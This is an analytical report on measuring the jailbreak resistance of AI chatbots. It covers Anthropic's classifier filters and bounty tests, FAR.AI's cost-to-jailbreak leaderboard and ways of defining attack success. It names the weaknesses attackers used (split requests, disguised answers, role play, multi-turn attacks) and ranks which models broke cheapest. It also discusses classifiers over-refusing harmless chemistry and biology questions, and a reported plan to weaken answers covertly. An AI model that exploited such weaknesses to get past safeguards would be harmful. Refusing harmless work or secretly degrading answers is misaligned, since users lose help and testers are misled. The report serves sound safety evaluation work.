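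Much of the missing information about the nuclear classifier wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic could publish the exact number of test prompts, how many were new to the classifier, and the share of real conversations it wrongly flagged. The NNSA could state whether Claude's answers had ever given its staff serious cause for concern, without describing those answers. If even that is too sensitive to publish, the agency could tell a congressional committee with the right clearance.

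Publishing test results is riskier for abuse material. Offenders would learn which image generator to use from a table showing which one fails most often, even if the table contained no prompts. Authorised testers should probably give the developer time to repair the model before publishing its attack success rate. They should then report the rates before and after the repair, along with the number of attempts, so readers can see whether the guardrail helped.

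That delay achieves less when the model is free to download. Ofcom cites research showing that users can remove the safety filters from open models fairly easily, and a developer can't recall copies that people already have. Hosting sites can still remove the model, so testers should contact them before publishing anything that identifies it.

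## Anthropic's classifiers: the same model tested with and without a filter

Anthropic tested its nuclear classifier on only a few hundred labelled prompts. The company has published much more about a related set of filters covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including attack success rates for one model with the filters on and off. Outsiders spent thousands of hours attacking these filters for prize money.

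### From written rules to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built the filters. Staff first write a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the filters should block and allow. Under the list for chemical weapons, the filters should block help with obtaining, making or spreading the most dangerous agents, but allow school chemistry, common medicines and cleaning products.

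A language model that has never learned to refuse then writes example requests and answers for each category. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these examples, rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and adds harmless requests from contractors. It trains two classifiers on the results. If a new threat appears, staff can change the rules and generate new examples without collecting real conversations.

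The list of allowed topics also helped the classifiers catch attacks. Without it, they were worse at telling harmless chemistry from dangerous chemistry, so they caught far fewer attacks for the same number of false alarms.

One classifier checks the request before Claude answers. The other rescores the answer after every token and stops it once the score passes a threshold, so a user may see the beginning of a harmful answer. In a test of about 10,000 attacks, 117 of the interrupted answers already contained harmful information.

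### The first bounty programme

Anthropic's first large test was of a prototype of its classifiers, which protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic worked with HackerOne and invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack the system, and 183 took an active part over two months. They received ten questions about weapons and had to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that would get Claude to answer all of them. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the method got Claude to answer.

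None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours attacking the model, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per hour.

A software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after each time the output classifier flagged an answer. As a result, one report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, although the classifier had correctly flagged its answers. A team that tested only the classifier would have missed the error.

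The prototype was also far too strict for customers, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. A filter that blocks this much is much harder to get past, so the bounty result is weak evidence of how well the later, more lenient versions resist attacks.

### The automated comparison

For the next version, Anthropic expanded the list of allowed topics, used smaller classifiers and limited the rules to chemical weapons. It then sent 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks to a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without the classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the public announcement of the work, gives these results:

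| Measure | Claude alone | Claude with classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 86% | 4.4% |
| Added refusals on ordinary traffic | None | 0.38 percentage points |
| Added computing cost | None | 23.7% |

The 86% is high partly because Sharma and colleagues had already discarded any attack that failed against a model with no safety training. A random selection of attacks would succeed less often. The comparison with 4.4% is still useful because both versions of the system faced the same kinds of attack.

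The figure for added refusals is less certain, because it represents about 19 of 5,000 conversations and the increase wasn't statistically significant. The classifiers also blocked harmless conversations about chemistry more often. Of 1,000 such conversations, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly blocked 26% of a set of very hard chemistry exam questions.

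Some of the improvement over the prototype came from covering fewer subjects. When Anthropic applied its better training methods to the prototype's broader rules, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. That is far below the prototype's 44%, but more than four times the 0.38% refused when the rules covered only chemical weapons.

### The public challenge of February 2025

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude protected by the chemical-weapons filters. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions, and an automatic grader checked whether each answer was detailed enough and showed them the result. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. Its chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so the count may leave out those who didn't pass it.

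Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, using methods such as role play and coded language. Anthropic judged one of the four methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline.

The challenge began without a prize, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quotes a critic who accused the company of getting the community to do its work for free. On February 5, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid the four winners a total of $55,000, or about $15 for each hour spent by all participants combined.

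The grader wrongly refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question, apparently because it was itself a safety-trained model. Anthropic found that regrading would have changed only 0.26% of results.

### The 2026 redesign

Attackers had found two weaknesses in the original design. They could split a harmful request into pieces that looked innocent, or get Claude to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the request. The output classifier checked only the answer, so it often missed disguised ones.

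In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. This cut the rate of serious flaws by more than half but needed 50% more computing. To save money, they added a smaller classifier that checked every exchange first and sent only suspicious ones to the larger classifier.

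In the final system, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal signals Claude already produces while answering, so it takes almost no extra compute. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combined both scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

Paid testers attacked each design. A serious flaw was an attack that answered at least six of eight weapons questions in half the detail of an unguarded model:

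| Design | Serious flaws | Attack queries | Flaws per 100,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Customer queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

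Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious flaw, which took 30 hours to find, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions.

The saving in computing is the clearest improvement. Anthropic puts the added cost of the final system at about 1%, down from 23.7%.

The evidence for better security is weaker because it depends on a single flaw. At the oldest design's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 flaws in 198,000 queries. If the new system were no better and flaws turned up independently, testers would still have about a 12% chance of finding at most one. The designs also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards between tests.

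Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% with the new design. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design, it refused only 0.073% of customer queries. The new design refused about a third fewer than that, and the two intermediate designs refused even fewer.

### One million harmless requests

As with the nuclear classifier's false alarms, even a low over-refusal rate adds up. Suppose a chatbot receives a million harmless requests. Nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, so the published refusal rates give a rough idea of how many it would turn away:

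| Version | Refusal rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 44% | 440,000 |
| Improved classifiers, same broad rules | 1.74% | 17,400 |
| Chemical-weapons version, 2025 | 0.38% | 3,800 |
| Final 2026 system | 0.05% | 500 |

The 3,800 wrongful refusals are in addition to any requests that Claude itself refuses. If the service also received ten real requests for help with a chemical weapon, the 2025 version would stop nine or ten of them, with about 400 wrongful refusals for each one stopped. The 2026 system would make about 50 for each one if it caught as many.

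An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused most often. At the refusal rate for chemistry conversations, a chemistry-teaching service would have 34,000 of every million requests refused, and its owner might reasonably switch to a competitor with weaker guardrails.

The classifiers also add computing costs. A company that spends $1 million running its model would pay another $237,000 for the 2025 classifiers, but only about $10,000 for the 2026 system. A developer can always block more attacks by lowering the threshold, which loses customers, or by running a larger classifier, which takes more computing.

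### What thousands of hours can prove

Nobody broke the system in 4,720 hours, but that does not show it is safe. Even if every hour were an equal and independent chance to break it, that record would be statistically consistent with one universal jailbreak about every 1,600 hours, and a large group of attackers could put in that many hours in a day.

An hour of red teaming by a beginner also reveals less than an hour by an expert. The best evidence comes from the 2026 design, which used a small classifier followed by a large one. Participants in the bounty programme sent it 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets the model to answer every question. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

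Incentives affect the result too. The first programme paid for answers with half the detail of a full one, so participants had little reason to add more. A maximum of $15,000 may also be too little to attract the best attackers, or to persuade someone with a valuable jailbreak to disclose it. In the public challenge, all four successes came after Anthropic added prize money, but by then participants had also had more time to practise.

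Some test conditions favoured attackers more than real life would. Participants in the first programme knew how the system worked and could resubmit after learning which answers had passed. In the public challenge, the grader gave immediate feedback, whereas a criminal might have to try a recipe in a laboratory to find out whether it was right. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge, while in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses.

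The tests also used only eight or ten prepared questions about weapons, all in a chatbot, so they don't measure the risk of fraud or of an agent leaking email. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because an attack that gets answers to only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap.

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps and a beginner needs help with most of them. In their simplified calculation, a beginner using an unguarded model succeeds at each step 95% of the time. With the prototype's filters, that rate falls to 77%, based on the best bounty hunter's results. The chance of finishing a ten-step process falls from 60% to 7%. For 50 steps, it falls from about 8% to two in a million.

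That is a good reason to treat universal jailbreaks as the most serious kind, but not a reason to ignore the others. The model assumes that an attacker can't recover from a bad answer by asking again, and it doesn't help when the process is short or the attacker needs only one missing detail.

Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two of the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tried. Developers can't count on this loss of accuracy as protection, though. *AI Security Leaderboard* cites newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable.

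The same caution applies to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. ITPro quotes the company as saying that neither outside red teams nor more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing had found a universal jailbreak. But Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* reports that Anthropic acknowledged Britain's AI Security Institute had made early progress towards one. The July tests for the *AI Security Leaderboard* found none, but they used only fixed attacks that didn't adapt to Claude's responses.

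Together, these tests suggest that the filters make a universal jailbreak much harder to find, but they don't show that a skilled and well-funded attacker would fail.

### The model behind the filter

The drop from 86% to 4.4% in the automated comparison came from the classifiers, not from any change to Claude. If a software error disabled them, or Anthropic offered the same model without them, those attacks would again succeed 86% of the time.

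Another experiment separated the layers more fully. Sharma and colleagues took a random 10% of the queries from the first bounty programme and ran them against several configurations:

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training or classifiers | About 16% |
| Safety training only | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

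Safety training made surprisingly little difference, but the attacks were unusual. Participants had often changed the questions to get them past the classifiers, and the answers then lacked the harmful details even when the model had no safeguards. These figures therefore don't show that safety training is nearly useless.

The 14% and the earlier 86% are both attack success rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected only by its safety training. They differ mainly because the tests used different attacks, model versions and grading rules. The filter's performance in either test doesn't help determine the success rate without it.

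A filter's test results also apply only to the harms its rules cover. The chemical-weapons classifiers' list of allowed topics included making fake identity documents and computer viruses, because those have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The classifiers were supposed to let such requests through, so only Claude's own training or another guardrail could stop them.

### Answers from a weaker model

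When a classifier flags a request to one of Anthropic's newer models, a less capable Claude model often answers it instead. This is called a fallback. Anthropic's own apps usually do this for flagged requests to Fable 5, and they tell the user. At Fable 5's launch, the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, and fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic still blocks some requests outright, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

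Over-refusal does less harm when there is a fallback, because a student with a harmless biology question still gets a reasonable answer. That allowed Anthropic to set very broad filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. In August, it rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. By then, the weaker model used as the fallback was Claude Opus 5.

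Fallbacks make test scores much harder to interpret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI scored Fable 5 two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions, the score was 93.18%, which ranked second among all models. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score was 55.56%, which ranked 94th.

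The difference implies that Opus 4.8 supplied about 38 of the 93 percentage points. The higher score reflects what customers get with fallback, and the lower score what they get without it. Neither score measures Fable 5's own scientific knowledge, because Fable 5 did not answer the blocked questions.

The effect depends heavily on the subject. The two methods gave 75.14% and 74.92% on Vals AI's overall index, so the overall score does not show the sharp drop in science.

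Testers also need to know which model wrote each answer. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that when a classifier blocks a request, developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal unless they have turned fallback on. In Anthropic's coding tool, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log entry, not in the answer. A red team that overlooked the entry could attribute Opus 4.8's harmful answers or refusals to Fable 5.

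Anthropic initially planned safeguards that would weaken Fable 5's help with building advanced AI, with no visible sign to users and no switch to another model, according to the model's safety document (quoted in Willison, 2026). An outside tester could not have told a deliberately weakened answer from the model's best. Willison later reported that, after an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made these interventions visible.

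Filters can also make safety scores misleading. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of security risks, pairs harmful prompts with similar harmless ones to measure both dangerous answers and over-refusal. If a provider's filter blocks a harmful prompt, the model gets a harm score of zero for that prompt, and if it blocks a harmless one, Fortress doesn't count the block as a refusal. A model whose filter blocked every prompt would therefore get a perfect score on both measures.

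The cleanest comparison would be between Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes as the same model with and without the safeguards. But Anthropic didn't release Mythos 5 to the public, so independent testers couldn't run that comparison. They can still report Fable 5's score with fallback, its score with refusals counted as failures, and the share of requests it answered itself. They also need to give the test date, because Anthropic's August update changed which questions reach Fable 5 but didn't include a new model.

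## FAR.AI's leaderboard: the price of finding a working attack

Anthropic's tests show how hard it is to get past one company's filters, but a criminal can try another company's model if Claude refuses to help. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI attacked four companies' leading models with the same methods and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a working attack on each. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* covers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

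### How FAR.AI ran the comparison

FAR.AI prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are for specific technical information, with no reason given, while the rest have an obvious harmful purpose. Two outside specialists reviewed each technical request. The specialists disagreed more about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with ordinary industrial work.

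The models mostly refused when FAR.AI asked directly for harmful content. With ten tries at each of the 360 requests, Grok gave a harmful answer to 15 requests, Gemini and Sol to one each, and Fable 5 to none.

FAR.AI then assembled 1,500 attack variants, mostly from techniques already shared in papers, code collections and online forums. A program made 1,000 of the variants by combining techniques at random, and one experienced red teamer designed the other 500.

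Running every variant on all 360 requests and all four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so FAR.AI eliminated weak variants in three rounds. In each domain, a variant had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests, then on 12 of 24 different requests, and finally on 54 of the full 72, or 75%. A variant that passed the last round counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. This standard is less strict than that of Anthropic's first bounty programme, which required one method to work on all ten questions.

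| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-designed variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Per variant tried, the expert did about 12 times better than random search against Grok and 26 times better against Gemini. Random search wasted many attempts on techniques that added little or made an attack less likely to work. The expert's jailbreaks also worked in more domains at once.

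The expert did best in the same domains where random variants did best, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. With only one expert, we can't tell how much of this advantage another person would have. Expertise made no difference to the count for Fable 5 and Sol, even though FAR.AI ran the first round on both models at a medium reasoning setting, which usually makes a model easier to jailbreak.

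### Average spending and search cost

FAR.AI reports the average spending per jailbreak, which is the total cost of queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks that random search found. This average is about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

These averages imply total testing costs of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. Gemini's average is higher mainly because FAR.AI found fewer jailbreaks, but also because testing it cost more, which is not evidence about the strength of its guardrails. Both totals are much less than the $114,400 of staff time in Ofcom's example, but they exclude the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit.

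An attacker doesn't need 63 jailbreaks, so FAR.AI also estimated the cost of searching for just one. Its imaginary attacker takes candidates (attack variants) from the pool in random order and gives each a quick test. Those that pass get a longer test, and the attacker stops at the first one that proves reliable. FAR.AI's formula for the expected cost amounts to:

**search cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates**

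The quick test takes 8 attempts and the full test takes 103. With 103 attempts, an attack that works 85% of the time has an 80% chance of passing, while one that works 75% of the time has only a 5% chance of being wrongly accepted.

Suppose each attempt costs $0.02 and 10% of candidates pass the quick test. Each candidate gets 8 attempts, and the one in ten that pass get another 95, so the average is 17.5 attempts, or $0.35 per candidate. If the attacker has to try 50 candidates, the search costs $17.50. Multiplying by 1.5 to correct for near-duplicates raises that to about $26.

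An attacker who skipped the quick test would make all 103 attempts with every candidate, at $2.06 per candidate. Fifty candidates would cost $103, or about $155 after the same correction. The quick test therefore cuts the cost by more than 80%.

The correction for near-duplicates is harder to justify. If ten working attacks are small variations on one trick, FAR.AI treats the model as having fewer real weaknesses and raises the estimated cost. But someone drawing candidates at random would, on average, find the first of ten similar attacks just as soon as the first of ten different ones. The correction helps in judging how exposed a model is, but it makes the estimate a less literal forecast of spending.

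These are FAR.AI's estimates for the two weaker models:

| Domain | Grok, with quick test | Grok, without | Gemini, with quick test | Gemini, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | None found | None found | None found | None found |

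The choice of measure even changes which domain looks weakest. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes Grok's weakest domain, cyberattacks, as "reachable for $24", a figure for average spending. By search cost, though, cyberattacks were the most expensive of the four domains in which random search broke Grok.

The post also says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain. The full report contradicts this, since neither random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

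FAR.AI recalculated the search costs under many settings. The dollar amounts changed a lot, but Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any single price.

### Where "more than $14,200" comes from

FAR.AI gives a search cost of "more than $14,200" for Fable 5 and Sol in every domain. This figure is a statistical lower bound that depends on how many variants FAR.AI tested, not the cost of a successful attack.

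If 1,000 random candidates all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in every 1,000 candidates of that kind would work. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then need to try more than about 333 candidates on average to find one that works. FAR.AI converts that minimum into dollars. If FAR.AI had tested 10,000 candidates without success, the minimum would have been about ten times higher for the same models.

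Grok and Gemini have the same $14,200 floor in biology, where random search also found no working attack against them. The floor is the same with and without the quick test, although that test made a large difference wherever FAR.AI had successes to measure. We therefore can't use this figure to judge whether Fable 5 is harder to break than Sol, or whether either is better protected in biology than Grok.

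FAR.AI's floor is a lower limit on the average cost of finding a working attack. A lucky attacker could spend much less, although FAR.AI describes the floor as the least an attacker would have to spend. If 3 in 1,000 candidates worked, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of finding a working one in the first 100, for less than a third of the average cost.

This affects the headline claim that the cost of breaking a model varies more than a hundredfold. The launch post compares Grok's average spending of $58 with the floor of roughly $14,000, but the floor is an estimate of search cost. Using search costs for both gives a gap of at least 69 times in cyber and 139 times in chemistry. The real gap could be far larger, since nobody knows how far the costs for the two stronger models exceed the floor.

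### How often the judge was wrong

An automatic judge marked the answers by checking whether they complied, addressed the request and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. To test the judge, FAR.AI's red teamers labelled 600 answers by hand. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. It missed a third of the successes in biology but 11.4% in cyber.

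These misses made the 75% threshold harder to reach. If the judge missed the same share of every attack's successes, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The share probably varied between attacks, because hundreds still passed. Even so, FAR.AI is more likely to have undercounted the jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini than to have overcounted them.

FAR.AI has less evidence about the judge's accuracy on the stronger models. The sample included 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none was a real success, so FAR.AI couldn't measure how many successes the judge would miss on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The judge would have had to miss nearly every success to hide weaknesses as widespread as Grok's, but it could have missed a rare weakness.

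FAR.AI had to create dangerous material to prepare its lists of harmful details. It collected ten answers to each request from a jailbroken DeepSeek model, 3,600 in all, and extracted the details from the answers that complied. It published only shortened transcripts but gave the full ones to the affected developers. Governments, AI developers and established security researchers can ask for the unredacted report.

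### The attacks FAR.AI left out

FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes approach after seeing the model's responses. Its variants could include a follow-up message, but that message had to be written in advance. It also tested only conversations, not agents with tools.

FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in the Cognitive Revolution interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that adaptive attacks can be much more powerful but also cost more. FAR.AI wanted a minimum standard that any model should meet rather than the hardest possible test, so a failure is much more informative than a pass.

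*Proprietary Problems*, by the technology company Cisco, shows how much a fixed set of prompts can miss. It compares single-message attacks with attacks that develop over several turns, on 15 models. The success rate rose from 2.19% to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4. It rose by more than 54 percentage points against Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1. Three Amazon models resisted the longer attacks better than the single-message ones, so adjusting a single-message score upwards isn't a reliable way to estimate the success rate of longer attacks.

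Gleave estimated that a determined expert could break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in weeks. Two working weeks would cost $8,000 at the $800 a day used in Ofcom's example. That can be less than the $14,200 floor because the floor applies only to someone searching at random through FAR.AI's pool.

### Measuring effort in hours

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Xander Davies, who works on the institute's attacks, gave these examples in a talk:

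| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Latest models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other harms compared with biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies credits the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers, rather than to models becoming more intelligent. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls the rise from minutes to hours a roughly 40-fold improvement. But AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

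The 40-fold figure is less precise than it sounds. Davies calls hours "a pretty rough metric", and the figure comes from only one pair of models. The team broke the older model with a public attack they already knew. If they hadn't known about that attack, the older model might have taken much longer to break, and the improvement would have looked smaller.

Attackers also improve with practice. If AISI's experts needed seven hours to break one model this year and seven hours to break another next year, the newer model might still have much better guardrails, because the experts would have become more skilled. Random search with a fixed toolkit avoids this problem, but the toolkit becomes out of date.

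Unlike FAR.AI's prices, expert hours include adaptive attacks, which is a large advantage. They also account for human skill, usually an attacker's scarcest resource. A measure based only on query fees can make an attack look cheap even when few people know how to carry it out.

### Measuring effort in computing

Dollar prices depend on what developers charge. If a company halved its fees, FAR.AI's search cost would fall by half even though the guardrails hadn't changed. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) avoids this problem by counting the arithmetic operations that computers perform during an attack. The total can include operations by the target, any model that writes the attacks, and the judge. Unlike the time an attack takes, which can vary enormously, this count doesn't depend on the type of chip or how efficiently someone uses it.

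That works well for a model researchers can run themselves. But *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that outsiders generally can't know exactly how much computing a commercial model uses per answer, so it gives each attack method the same number of calls to the target instead. Anyone can count calls, but the count doesn't include the computing the attacker uses between them.

Others adjust the success rate itself. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives less credit to successes that need more queries, but in its experiments a success keeps at least 80% of its credit however many queries it takes. An attack that always succeeds but needs many queries can therefore outscore one that succeeds quickly three times out of four.

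*TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per request by the success rate, then compares the result with and without a defence. Suppose an attacker averages 10 queries per request and succeeds half the time against an unprotected model, which comes to 20 queries per success. If a filter raises the average to 15 queries and cuts the success rate to 5%, each success takes 300 queries, 15 times as many. This comparison would be especially useful to a developer deciding whether a guardrail is worth its price, but outsiders can rarely test a commercial model with its filters off.

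None of these measures shows how much harm a successful attack could do. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a severity scale that considers what a jailbreak enables and how widely it works, as well as how easy it is to use. A $100 jailbreak that produces vague advice may be less urgent than a $10,000 one that produces a complete attack plan.

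### Why some companies' models held and others didn't

FAR.AI recorded how often each company's system blocked a request before the model wrote anything. These are the figures for the technical requests, with no jailbreak applied:

| Domain | Grok | Gemini | Sol | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 80.6% | 97.2% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Chemical | 38.9% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.8% | 0% | 19.9% | 100% |
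| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 100% |

All four companies blocked most biology requests at this stage, which probably helps explain why random search found no universal jailbreak in that domain. Sol's system let most chemistry and explosives requests through to the model, yet no attack passed the 75% bar in those domains, so other layers, such as safety training or checks on the answer, must have stopped the attacks.

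Google and SpaceXAI can evidently build stronger guardrails, because they have done so for biology. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in the earlier Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the expert found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3.

Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that companies started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that safeguards take about a year to refine. Dangerous questions are also easier to separate from harmless ones in biology than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive manufacturing knowledge has ordinary uses. Gleave also said that one developer might treat a serious jailbreak as an emergency, while another replied that fixing that kind of flaw wasn't on its roadmap.

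Fable 5 blocked all of FAR.AI's attacks, but its filters also catch some harmless questions. When Gleave asked it how sake is fermented, for example, its broad biology filter passed the question to a weaker model. FAR.AI's test included no harmless requests, so it couldn't detect over-refusal. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Anthropic struck a better balance than Google between safety and usefulness.

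Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Combining the index with a cost estimate would give buyers a fairer comparison than either alone.

The cheapest option for a criminal may not be on FAR.AI's leaderboard. The July edition excluded downloadable models, although Gleave said FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours to break one. FAR.AI plans to include them once it has worked out a fair standard. Better guardrails on Grok and Gemini would still help, especially where those models are more capable than the downloadable ones, but criminals could still use the downloadable models.

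### Newer models

FAR.AI said it would update the leaderboard with each major release. In November 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still showed July's figures, and all four companies have since released newer models. The results are best read as a comparison of the models each company was selling in July.

A separate ranking from August matched FAR.AI's at both extremes. In *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026), a monthly review by the security company F5, Fable 5 entered at the top for security and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 at the bottom. But SpaceXAI's position appears to have changed quickly, since F5's later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts Grok 4.7 third.

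OpenAI's newer model also did better than Google's in a more recent test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon. These are success rates per attempt, so we can't infer from them whether Google has raised the cost of finding a universal jailbreak above the few hundred dollars it took for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

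## How the definition of success changes the result

Two attack success rates can measure very different things because researchers may count different events as a success, allow different numbers of tries, or rely on different judges.

### One hundred answers, three success rates

Suppose a red team sends a chatbot 100 harmful requests, once each. The chatbot refuses 60. It answers the other 40, but 22 of those answers are too vague or off-topic to help a criminal. The remaining 18 contain relevant harmful content, but specialists find mistakes in 12 that would make the instructions fail, which leaves six that are correct and usable.

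| What counts as success | Answers that count | Rate with one try | Rate if any of ten tries counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model did not refuse | 40 | 40% | 99.4% |
| It gave relevant harmful content | 18 | 18% | 86.3% |
| It gave correct and usable help | 6 | 6% | 46.1% |

All three one-try rates are accurate for the same set of answers. The 40% would be useful to a developer checking whether the model follows its refusal policy, while the 6% is a better measure of the danger of someone making a weapon. For insults or hate speech, "correct and usable" means very little, so the 18% is the better figure.

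Gaps in real tests can be even larger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave attacks in languages that are scarce in training data a 96.0% success rate. A language-model judge with stricter scoring rules gave them 2.7%. Keyword matching can count a refusal in Zulu as a success because it contains no English refusal phrase, which may explain part of the gap. The judge may also have missed harmful content in languages it handles poorly.

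The requests themselves may not be harmful, in which case a high success rate reveals little about safety. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 "harmful" requests from an earlier study and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules in one case, clearly wouldn't in two, and was borderline in seven.

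### Ten tries instead of one

The last column of the table uses the formula 1 − (1 − p)^10, where p is the chance that one try succeeds. The chance that a try fails is 1 − p, so (1 − p)^10 is the chance that all ten fail.

The formula assumes that the tries are independent and that p is the same for every request, but real requests differ. If six of the 100 requests always worked and the other 94 never did, the success rate would be 6% after one try and still 6% after ten, not the 46% the formula predicts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the chance of success as an unknown that varies, instead of using a single average. The formula can also give too low a figure, because an attacker who learns from each failure may improve with every try.

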